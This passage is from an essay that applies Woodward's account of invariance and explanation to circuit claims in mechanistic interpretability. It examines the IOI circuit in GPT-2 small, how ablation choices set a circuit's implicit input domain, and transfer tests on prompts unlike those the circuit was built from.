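Woodward takes an example of a fragile generalization from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver can work out exactly how a car's top speed depends on how far she presses the gas pedal. The relationship fails on a hill, in a headwind, with different fuel, after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs, or if she stamps on the pedal hard enough to break it. Within its range, the relationship still explains the car's speed, because pressing the pedal less would have made the car slower. But this explanation is shallow compared with one based on the engineering principles behind the engine. Those principles hold through nearly all of these changes, so an engineer can use them to answer many more questions about what would have happened under other conditions.

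One range is clearly larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some conditions where that law fails. Many pairs of generalizations can't be ranked this way. If one circuit claim holds for 15 templates and a rival claim holds for 20 others, neither range contains the other, and counting templates would not settle which is larger in any useful sense.

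Woodward adds that some changes matter more than others, and that which ones matter most depends on the field. Economists aren't troubled that brain surgery could make a selfish buyer generous, but they are troubled if a relationship breaks down when people get new information. The economist Robert Lucas made an influential criticism of this kind about the Phillips curve, a historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment. He argued that the trade-off would disappear soon after a government tried to exploit it, because workers and employers would come to expect the higher prices. The curve would then fail under the intervention policymakers care most about.

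Circuit research has no comparable list of changes. Swapping one first name for another is the easiest change to make, and the templates test it thoroughly. But someone predicting the model's behaviour is more likely to need the claim to hold when the wording, the number of people mentioned, or the kind of text changes. Joshi and colleagues mention circuits that pass an ablation test on one set of inputs but are brittle when the distribution changes, which is a serious failure if the goal is to predict behaviour.

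A range can also be too scattered to be of any use. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start from Galileo's law that the height h from which an object falls is proportional to the square of the time t it takes, or h = at². They then add a term that is zero at a few chosen heights:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

The altered law gives the right answer at the heights h₀ to hₙ and the wrong answer at heights between them. Hitchcock and Woodward compare it to a stopped clock, and suggest requiring that a generalization hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. Prompts have no obvious equivalent of nearby heights, but small edits, such as replacing a verb, adding an adverb or reordering the clauses, are a reasonable substitute. A circuit claim that held for all 15 templates but failed after most such edits would have the same defect as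 the altered law.

### One model or many

Woodward distinguishes how far a generalization holds for one system from how many systems it fits. His example is a spring that obeys Hooke's law, F = −KX, where X is the distance someone has stretched it, F is the force with which it pulls back, and K is a constant for springs of that type. The generalization's *range of invariance* depends on how much one can stretch or heat such a spring before the equation fails. Its *scope* depends on how many springs, or kinds of spring, obey the equation. Even if only one spring obeyed it, the equation could be highly invariant for that spring and explain its behaviour. Woodward thinks that finding more such springs would not improve the explanation.

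Woodward gives two reasons for distinguishing scope from invariance. Scope concerns the systems that actually exist, whereas invariance concerns what would happen under changes that may never occur. Invariance also requires a change that one could make to the system itself. One can stretch a copper spring, but there may be no meaningful way to turn it into a plastic one while keeping it the same spring.

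The same distinction applies to circuits. Giving GPT-2 small a different prompt is like stretching the spring, so it tests the range of invariance. Looking for the circuit in another model tests breadth across systems. Wang and colleagues briefly looked at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. They again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names. This result limits the claim's breadth but has no bearing on how well the circuit explains GPT-2 small. Similarly, finding the same circuit in ten models using the same 15 templates would not show that its range is wide, because no other prompts would have been tested.

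Wang and colleagues compare their study to work on model organisms, the species that biologists study in detail in the hope of learning about others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) discusses what would justify generalizing from one model to others. Trott lists five respects in which parts of two models might correspond: what they do, when they form in training, where they are, how they connect to other parts, and which region of the space of possible weights they occupy.

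To try this out, Trott looked for "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting points. The heads usually formed after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, but they formed in different layers, even among versions of the same size. So a claim about when these heads form would carry over to other Pythia models better than a claim about which layer they are in. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

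Trott also suggests in passing that prompts could be another way the cases under study vary, alongside architecture, training data and starting weights. Woodward's distinction is a good reason to treat prompts separately from the other three. The study includes a small test of range, since the heads behaved much the same on each of the ten input stories. That result would stand even if no other model had such heads.

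### Two ways to write a limited claim

Suppose a generalization G holds within some domain D and fails outside it. One way to report this is to state G and specify separately that it holds within D. Woodward calls this *independent specification*. The alternative, *exception incorporation*, puts the restriction into the generalization itself, as in "whenever a case is in D, G". This version has no exceptions, so it appeals to anyone who thinks explanations require exceptionless laws.

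The two claims are equivalent for the purposes of testing, since a failure of G inside D would refute both. But Woodward argues that they imply different things about what improves an explanation and about how much a person must know to give one.

His first example is general relativity, which physicists expect to fail below the Planck length, a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. If it fails only there, adding "above the Planck length" to the claim that Einstein's field equations hold removes all the exceptions. But the longer claim is no better at explaining why the sun bends starlight, and nobody can use it to work out what would happen below the Planck length, except that the equations would be wrong. A theory of gravity that covered both scales would be a real improvement. Woodward also points out that the sun's mass helps to bend the light, whereas being above the Planck length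 is a condition for applying the theory and doesn't cause anything.

Physicists can at least state that boundary simply, but biologists often have to find it case by case. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each gene of a pair has a probability of 0.5 of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. The law fails where there is *meiotic drive*, in which one gene gets into more than its share of these cells. L. C. Dunn discovered that a gene involved in taillessness in house mice does this. Mendel's law doesn't list such genes, so nobody could have identified this one from the law alone. Dunn wrote that biologists routinely assume equal probabilities, and that direct evidence and successful application usually justify the assumption.

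This affects what someone has to know to explain something. Physicists used Maxwell's equations to explain electrical and magnetic phenomena long before they knew that the equations fail at scales where quantum effects matter. They needed to know that their case was inside the domain, but not where the domain ended. If the restriction were part of the law, they could not have stated the law.

Woodward thinks a law's content should be precise even if the boundaries of its domain are vague. For example, theories that treat people as rational maximizers work better for party leaders than for ordinary voters, who have little to gain from careful calculation. "When the stakes are high" is a useful guide to where such theories apply, but including it in their basic principles would make those principles vague.

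Even when a boundary is specified independently, a researcher can still move it after a failure if it is vague, which is what worried the sceptics about hedges. Woodward lets the boundary stay vague only if there is good evidence that the case in question is well inside it. Maxwell's equations had a long record of success on many kinds of phenomena. The IOI claim has a record of success on only one family of templates, so its users can be confident about new names in those templates and little else.

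### When the boundary belongs to the explanation

The IOI claim seems easy to write in the form Woodward prefers: GPT-2 small chooses the name that isn't repeated, and this holds for prompts in which only one name is repeated. But this restriction is unlike the Planck length, because repetition has an effect: the second step of the proposed algorithm removes repeated names, so which names are repeated determines the answer. Of the two names introduced at the start, only John, only Mary, both, or neither may be repeated. The restriction keeps the first two cases, in which the algorithm yields one answer, and excludes the other two, in which it doesn't.

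Woodward discusses both kinds of boundary. Some laws fail at extreme values of the variables they contain, as the ideal gas law does at high pressure. Others fail when a factor they omit becomes important, as Newton's law of gravitation, which doesn't mention velocity, does for objects moving at close to the speed of light. The condition "only one name is repeated" is more like the limit on pressure. Treating it only as a note about where the claim applies overlooks that the claim is incomplete about its own main variable.

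Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to add variables for conditions that the original generalization took for granted. Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the earth's surface. Newton's laws also cover falls on Mars, because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. The Hardy–Weinberg law in genetics predicts how common each combination of genes will be in the next generation, assuming no migration, mutation or meiotic drive, among other things. Population geneticists have longer equations that include these factors as variables and treat their absence as a special case.

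The number of times each name occurs is an obvious candidate for the missing variable in IOI. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on prompts in which "Mary" occurs once, twice or three times (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). The table combines their averages for the full model with the earlier averages. "Mary" is always the right answer, and a positive figure means the model favours it.

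| Occurrences of "John" | Occurrences of "Mary" | Logit difference, Wang and colleagues | Logit difference, Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.64 | not measured |
| 2 | 2 | 1.23 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3 | not measured | 1.23 |

In the last two rows, the three-step algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output, but the model still favours "Mary" on average. The model does not simply suppress the more frequent name either, since the figure in the last row would then be negative. In the third row, the counts are the same in both studies but the results are quite different. The two teams used different templates, so the wording or the positions of the names must also matter.

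Hitchcock and Woodward describe a similar problem with a formula that relates a plant's height to the total water it receives. If a gardener pours all the water on at the end of the season, the plant won't grow as the formula predicts. The variable is too coarse, and they suggest replacing it with the amount of water in each week. The equivalent for IOI would be to replace the number of times each name occurs with the position and grammatical role of each occurrence. An account that related the logit difference to those variables would include the original claim as a special case and also cover prompts that repeat both names. It might fit the original templates slightly less well, since Hitchcock and Woodward warn that broader theories are often less accurate in any one setting than a formula fitted to that setting.

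Other restrictions need not be part of the explanation. GPT-2 small can process at most 1,024 tokens, so the claim covers no prompt longer than that, but this limit does not help explain why the model answers "Mary" to a short prompt. The restriction to single-token names is harder to classify. The algorithm operates on names, regardless of how many tokens each contains. The duplicate token heads, however, detect earlier copies of a token, so how they process a name split into two tokens is a question about the mechanism. Whether a restriction belongs to the explanation can therefore depend on whether the claim is about the algorithm or the heads.

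### What a limited circuit account explains

By Woodward's standard, the IOI circuit explains why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" on a template prompt. It lets us predict that the model would have answered "John" if "Mary" had been the repeated name, and that the name movers would have attended differently if the S-inhibition heads had sent a different signal. Wang and colleagues made both kinds of change and saw roughly these results. The circuit's failures on other prompts don't invalidate this explanation, just as the mice don't invalidate Mendelian explanations of inheritance in peas.

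This standard is low, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a generalization counts as invariant if it holds for just two values of one of its variables, provided that interventions produce those values. A circuit claim could meet this requirement with a single template and two names. Lange objected that Woodward's account fails to separate laws from accidents, and so can't account for the explanatory power of laws. Circuit researchers don't need their claims to be laws, but the objection is a reason not to read too much into the word "explains", which can correctly describe both a claim that holds for a single template and one that holds for most English sentences.

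A user also has to know that the prompt she wants to explain is inside the range. The published experiments are good evidence of that for a template prompt. If the prompt is a newspaper sentence, she would first have to patch the relevant heads on it and check that the answer changes as the claim predicts.

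## How the prompts and the ablation method set a circuit's input range

Papers rarely define a circuit's input domain, but readers can infer much of it from how researchers found the circuit. Most automated methods follow the steps Rai and colleagues set out. Researchers choose a task, build a dataset for it, score every edge on every example, average the scores, keep the top-ranked edges, and test the result on held-out prompts. Each step narrows the claim, either by leaving out some inputs or by hiding part of what the model does with the rest.

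### Templates and word lists

For IOI, Wang and colleagues filled the places and objects in their 15 templates from a list of only 20 words. With two name orders per template and 100 first names, there are 297,000 combinations before counting the choices of place and object. Every prompt has one of only 30 forms, so a large sample is narrower evidence than its size suggests. A later version of the dataset has only eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, suspect that the circuit could behave very poorly on other objects.

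A circuit can work on prompts whose words differ from those used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, and searched for circuits in five Pythia models. The circuits for different bands contained different edges but worked on one another's prompts. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. However, meaning hardly matters when copying arbitrary tokens, so this is weak evidence about prompts containing names, places and gifts.

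Researchers often also discard the prompts that the model gets wrong. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein models fill in a hidden amino acid when a segment of the protein occurs twice. The models were right about 79% of the time when the two copies differed slightly, and the circuit analysis used only those correct predictions. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain success, but nobody can tell from a new input alone whether it is one the circuit describes. Including the errors may not help. Zhang and colleagues included them when studying a set of school science questions, where errors made up 38.4% of the discovery examples, and the circuits still matched the model less well on its errors than on its correct answers.

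### What the reference leaves unchanged

The next step pairs each prompt x with a reference input x′. To score an edge e, the method measures how the output m, here the logit difference, changes when that edge alone takes its value from the reference:

S(e, x, x′) = m(x, with e set to its value on x′) − m(x)

If the edge carries the same value on both inputs, its score is zero, however much the model relies on it. Faster methods estimate the score by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the two values, so they also give zero. An edge can therefore enter the circuit only if it carries something that differs between the prompt and its reference. When researchers later test the circuit, the ablated components still supply whatever the two inputs have in common, so the test doesn't reveal that these edges are missing.

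In the usual IOI pairs, only the names differ, so the circuit can't include whatever part of the model uses "gave a drink to" to predict that a name comes next. What patching misses also depends on how the reference prompt changes the names. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the signals about the repeated name, from several kinds of reference prompt. The table gives an example of three kinds for the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Without patching, the average logit difference was 3.55.

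| Reference input | What changes | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name is repeated | 1.77 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Where the repeated name first occurs | −0.99 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Both | −3.16 |

When the reference prompt swaps the two names throughout, as in the first row, patching these heads causes a drop of 1.78. With the reference in the last row, the drop is 6.71, so the same heads look nearly four times as important. After a full swap, the repeated name is still the first one in the sentence, so the patch preserves the signal about its position.

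The difference is larger for the duplicate token and induction heads, which produce the position signal. Patching them from references with a changed position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, but less than 8% when the references had different names in the same positions. A researcher who used only references with different names could leave these heads out of the circuit and see little drop in its performance.

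The reference prompt can also keep the names and change the template. Wang and colleagues tried a mild version of this, with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Patching the S-inhibition heads from these prompts moved the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57, so by this test the heads at the centre of the circuit appear to have no effect. A bigger change would be to use "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to" as the reference. In principle this could reveal components that respond to the wording, but the logit difference would miss any that raise both names' logits equally. The templates also don't line up, so patching by position could put a verb's activations where a name's should be, and a head might look necessary only because the patch disrupted it.

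Sheng and Fu use this pair of references to argue that one can't tell from behaviour alone whether such differences reflect the mechanism or the choice of reference. Swapping the names helps to show how the model chooses between Mary and John in a given sentence, whereas changing the template helps to show how the sentence affects the answer when the names stay the same. A circuit found with one reference is not evidence about the question the other addresses.

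A reference can also add information that the prompt lacks. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso evaluated circuits, they paired every prompt with every reference, so a prompt and its reference could differ in more than the names. One of the circuits completes the parameter list in the documentation of a Python function. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same reference, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the prompt didn't contain it.

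### Averaging the scores and choosing a cutoff

An edge's score depends on both the prompt and the reference paired with it, so Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the score as a random variable. When they calculated scores exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean.

Averaging favours edges that matter a little on every prompt over edges that matter a lot on a few. An edge with an effect of 1.0 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt. Averaging can also merge several mechanisms into one circuit. Researchers then keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, usually a faithfulness of at least 80%. The score is the same whether the missing 20% is spread evenly over the prompts or concentrated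 in one kind of prompt.

Méloux and colleagues show how much these choices can matter in Greater-Than, a task in which a model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In a small Llama model, one search method found a circuit of 28 edges when it used mean replacement values and summed the scores. Switching to values from individual references gave 16 edges, all among the 28. Then switching from the sum to the median score gave 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28. All three circuits disagreed with the model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so error rate is no basis for choosing among them.

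The final test uses held-out prompts, which normally come from the same generator as the prompts used to find the circuit. This guards against a circuit that fits only those prompts. But for IOI, the held-out prompts are new combinations of the same names, words and templates.

### Mean ablation and token positions

A circuit found with mean ablation depends on the whole distribution of reference prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, the replacement values would have kept the information that a name is repeated, and the ablated heads could have supplied part of the answer.

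Because each template has its own averages, a head's replacement value is its average output at a particular position in a particular template. A sentence from outside the 15 templates has no such value. To run the circuit on that sentence, someone must first write new reference prompts and decide what they should share with it. Until then, the quantity reported as 87% is undefined for that sentence.

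The IOI circuit also specifies the token position at which each head acts, and it contains only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. This is more precise than claiming that the heads matter somewhere in the prompt, but it applies only to prompts that have the right positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) lists five positions for IOI: the indirect object, the first occurrence of the subject, the token after it, the second occurrence of the subject, and the last token.

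Most automated methods add up an edge's scores over all positions. The circuit can then run on prompts of any length, but it treats an edge as equally relevant at every position. Effects of opposite sign at different positions can cancel, and many small effects can outweigh one large one. When Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for IOI with and without cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% differed, compared with 3.9% between samples ranked the same way. They instead use a *schema* that labels stretches of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. Prompts can then vary in length, but each must contain the same roles in the same order, which makes part of the input domain explicit.

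### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed early on, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that these details matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then tested the same IOI circuit in different ways. The original method, which mean-ablates whole heads at specific token positions, had given a faithfulness score of 87%. Other methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

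Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When edge ablation respected token positions, the median score was well over 100%, which is worrying because this test comes closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Ignoring token positions lowered the score, as did using values from single references instead of means. The circuit scored higher on prompts in which the repeated name comes first.

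The score rose steadily with the number of reference prompts used to compute each mean. Wang and colleagues had averaged about seven per template. If the prompts are independent, a mean over seven still has about 38% (1/√7) of the standard deviation of a single prompt, so it partly reflects the particular names in those prompts.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose that the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) defends it because discovery methods also sum over prompts, and treats the extreme percentages on near-undecided prompts as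 artifacts. The defence is sound, but with this calculation, prompts on which the model strongly prefers one name dominate the score.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should have been clear. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge is unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three search algorithms based on resampling seemed to fail when an earlier study tested them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resample ablation.

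Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Some of the disagreement is avoidable, since a claim about edges should be tested by ablating edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. There is no similar rule for choosing between zero and mean ablation, because the choice depends on whether the circuit is meant to include the step that makes the model output a name at all.

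### What later work changed

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues assigns each prompt a fixed reference, so every method uses the same contrast. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes the same setup. MIB also scores circuits at many sizes instead of at one cutoff, and its private IOI test set uses names and objects that are not in the public data. Using new words is an improvement on recombining the same ones, but it does not test new sentence structures.

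Fixing the reference makes methods comparable but doesn't widen any circuit's input range. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one method found circuits with an error of 0.03 (0 is best) when it used reference values and 0.29 when it used means. Mueller and colleagues expected reference values to give better circuits, partly because the benchmark's evaluation also uses them.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They defined the better circuit as the one that more often answered new prompts with a valid later year, for Greater-Than, or with the same answer as the full model, for the other tasks. On Greater-Than, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. On IOI, the figures were 6.1% under resample ablation,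 24.7% under mean ablation and 19.5% under zero ablation. They attribute these errors to ablation changing the inputs to the remaining components, which means a circuit can score well by working well on those altered inputs. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 chosen errors. However, their test on new prompts also uses resampling, which favours resampling in the comparison, so the results are better evidence that ablation methods disagree than that resampling is right.

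### The choices behind an input domain

Some of the choices in this process limit the prompts that the evidence covers, and others determine what counts as success on those prompts. Together they make up a circuit's implicit input domain:

- the task and the templates that represent it
- the words allowed in each slot, including limits such as one token per name
- the rule for discarding prompts, such as those the model gets wrong
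- the reference for each prompt, and therefore what the two have in common
- the replacement value and, if it is a mean, the prompts behind it
- the parts that researchers ablate (heads or edges) and the token positions at which they do so
- the measure of the model's output
- the method of combining scores across prompts and positions
- the circuit size or faithfulness at which the search stops
- the source of the held-out prompts

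## Running circuits on prompts unlike those they were built from

In a *transfer test*, researchers run a circuit on inputs outside its implicit input domain and measure its faithfulness there. The result means little unless the circuit also works on the kind of prompts it was built from. With one search method, Rai and colleagues got faithfulness scores below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases on the same kind of data they had used to find the circuit. They warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from how such circuits perform on other data.

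The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small works on the prompts it was built from, and its transfer to other prompts has been tested unusually thoroughly. The heads carried over to the new prompts, but the algorithm and the faithfulness score did not.

### Prompts that repeat both names

Nainani and colleagues wrote two variants of the IOI prompt on which the three-step algorithm should fail. A *DoubleIO* prompt begins "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy" and continues with "John gave a drink to". A *TripleIO* prompt adds "Mary sat on a bench" before the sentence about John. The right answer to both is still "Mary".

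Since the algorithm has no answer when both names are repeated, a circuit that carried it out should do badly on these prompts.

Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts of each kind and ran the full model and the original 26-head circuit on them, using mean ablation. Faithfulness in the table is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's, with no baseline subtracted.

| Prompts | Text inserted about Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
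|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | none | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | "Mary was happy." | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model's logit difference shrinks with each extra "Mary", though a difference of 2.118 still gives the right name about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The circuit chose the right name almost every time on both variants, and its average logit difference was slightly higher on TripleIO prompts than on the original ones. On task performance alone, the circuit generalizes better than the model it is supposed to explain.

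### How ablation supplies the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation, and named the effect *S2 hacking*, after the label S2 for the second occurrence of the subject, here the second "John". It works as follows on a DoubleIO prompt:

1. In the full model, some heads signal at the second "John" that John is a repeated name, and the same heads signal at the second "Mary" that Mary is.
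2. The circuit includes these heads only at the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the prompts used to find it. Mean ablation therefore removes the signal about Mary.
3. The S-inhibition heads receive only the signal about John, so they lower the name movers' attention to "John" and not to "Mary".
4. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

The position labels, not the circuit, determine which of the two repeated names to suppress. Whoever marks a token as S2 has already decided which name is the subject, and so which answer is wrong. This didn't matter on the original prompts, where only one name was repeated.

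The attention patterns support this account. For each head, Nainani and colleagues divided attention to the token that leads to the right answer by attention to the token that leads to the wrong one. In the full model, this ratio was close to 1, meaning roughly equal attention, for duplicate token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero), induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6. In the circuit, all four heads attended more to the tokens that lead to "Mary", and the ratio for head 8.6 was above 2. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attended much more to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually gets DoubleIO prompts right.

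The circuit should be compared with the full model on the same new prompts, because the name mover heads changed much more in the full model than in the circuit. Comparing the circuit's attention on old and new prompts would not have revealed the problem, since attention to the relevant token changed by no more than 0.05 for most of the circuit's heads.

### What carried over

To find out how the full model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on each one. They found only the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit has ten connections (edges) that the original circuit lacks, which carry information from the second "Mary" through the duplicate token and previous token heads. The TripleIO circuit has those ten and another ten for the third "Mary". The original 110 edges make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the TripleIO circuit.

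Adding the extra edges lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621 on DoubleIO prompts and from 3.174 to 0.974 on TripleIO prompts. The new values are 77% and 79% of the full model's. The larger circuits do the task less well, but they explain the model better because their logit differences are closer to its own.

But they explain only part of the model's choice. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit did better when "Mary" was the first name in the prompt. Head 2.2, a previous token head, mostly attends to whichever name came first, so it may help decide which name the model suppresses. Nainani and colleagues left the rest of that mechanism to later work, so we have a list of the DoubleIO circuit's components but not its complete algorithm.

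They conclude that the IOI circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Its heads do, since they matter on all three kinds of prompt. But the original list of edges is adequate only for the original prompts, the three-step algorithm gives an answer only on those prompts, and the score of 0.895 describes only them. No single statement of where "the circuit" holds would be correct for the heads, edges, algorithm and score.

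Even for the heads, the evidence extends only slightly beyond the 15 templates, because the new prompts are the old ones with one or two clauses inserted. Several of the TripleIO templates also mention the object twice, so they change more than how often Mary's name appears.

Outperforming the model is a sign that a circuit leaves something out, and it happens on ordinary IOI prompts too. On prompts where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name, Zhang and colleagues found that the 26-head circuit repeated the mistake only 15.2% of the time under mean ablation and gave the right answer on the rest. Adding heads at 63 more positions raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a fresh set of prompts, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this study, so a circuit can have the same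 problem even when its score is just below 1.

### Simplified models

A circuit simplifies a model by leaving components out. Researchers also simplify the components they keep, for example by reducing an attention head's query and key vectors to a few dimensions to see what it attends to. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models simplified this way still behave like the originals on unfamiliar data.

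They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. The first layer seems to compute how deeply each position is nested, and the attention head in the second layer uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

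Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways. The first kept only the directions in which the head's query and key vectors varied most. The second grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Both were fitted to 1,000 training strings. The third, *one-hot attention*, gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring position, so it needed no data.

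On new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, a simplified, four-dimensional version of the model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions often differed from the original's, so someone relying on it would have expected failures that didn't happen.

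The original model's accuracy also fell on deeper nesting, to about 75%. An eight-dimensional version did worse, missing some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. A version with one-hot attention matched the original closely on every other test but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings, much as the IOI circuit was on DoubleIO prompts. Testing a simplified model can therefore underestimate or overestimate the original's accuracy on new inputs, depending on how researchers simplified it.

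Part of the explanation seems to be that the simplified vectors capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is often enough to find the right bracket in a familiar string, but not in a new one. These methods keep whatever varies most in the sample, and a feature that varies little in the sample may be essential on other inputs. Patching similarly misses anything that is the same in a prompt and its reference. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that it could still miss features the model represents weakly.

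Similar gaps appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. With one attention head simplified at a time, the models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement did not change noticeably on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

The gap was largest when the next character belonged to a word from earlier in the function. In that case, simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. Gaps were smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which depend more on nearby text. This is not encouraging for circuits that rely on copying a particular earlier word, like the one for IOI. However, the models were small, and the experiments simplified single heads, not whole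 circuits.

### Predicting a model's rule from familiar data

The studies so far checked an explanation against behaviour on new inputs after the fact. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict that behaviour by examining models only on familiar data. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Let *n* be the length of a string, and let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among its first *j* symbols. Two rules fit the training data:

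- Equal count: o(n) = c(n)
- Nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model that learned either rule could label them all correctly. The string ")(" satisfies only the equal-count rule, because it closes a bracket before opening one. Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings of this kind to test which rule each model had learned.

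All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their labels for the new ones varied widely. Sixty-six labelled every new string true, as the equal-count rule requires. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90% of them false, as the nested rule requires, and many others were in between. Eighteen of the one-layer models labelled a new string true if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, since it would have mislabelled about half of the false ones, so testing them only on familiar strings would not have revealed it.

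The prediction used what each head attended to at the end of a string. A position violates the nested rule if closing brackets outnumber opening brackets up to that point. A head counted as *hierarchical* if it attended more to violations than to other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both, or less on at least 80% of them. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings false, as the nested rule requires. The method missed some of these models, since only 68% of those that labelled most of the new strings false had a hierarchical head.

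Li and colleagues also found that, 85% of the time, this test ranked a randomly chosen model that follows the nested rule above one that doesn't. Predictions based on a model's depth, width and regularization strength (how strongly training penalized large weights) were right 95% of the time if the researchers already had results from models trained with the same settings. For new combinations of depth and regularization, those predictions were right 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 73% for the head test.

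Ablation was much less informative. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A component that seems unimportant on the prompts used to find a circuit could therefore matter a great deal on other prompts.

Ablation also showed that a head's presence can predict that a model follows a rule even if the head doesn't help it do so. Some hierarchical heads always favoured violations, and ablating attention in models with these heads made them follow the nested rule less. *Sign-matching* heads, which attend to violations only if the string's last position is a violation, were more common. Having such a head predicted that a model would follow the nested rule, yet ablating attention in these models made them follow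 it more. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones.

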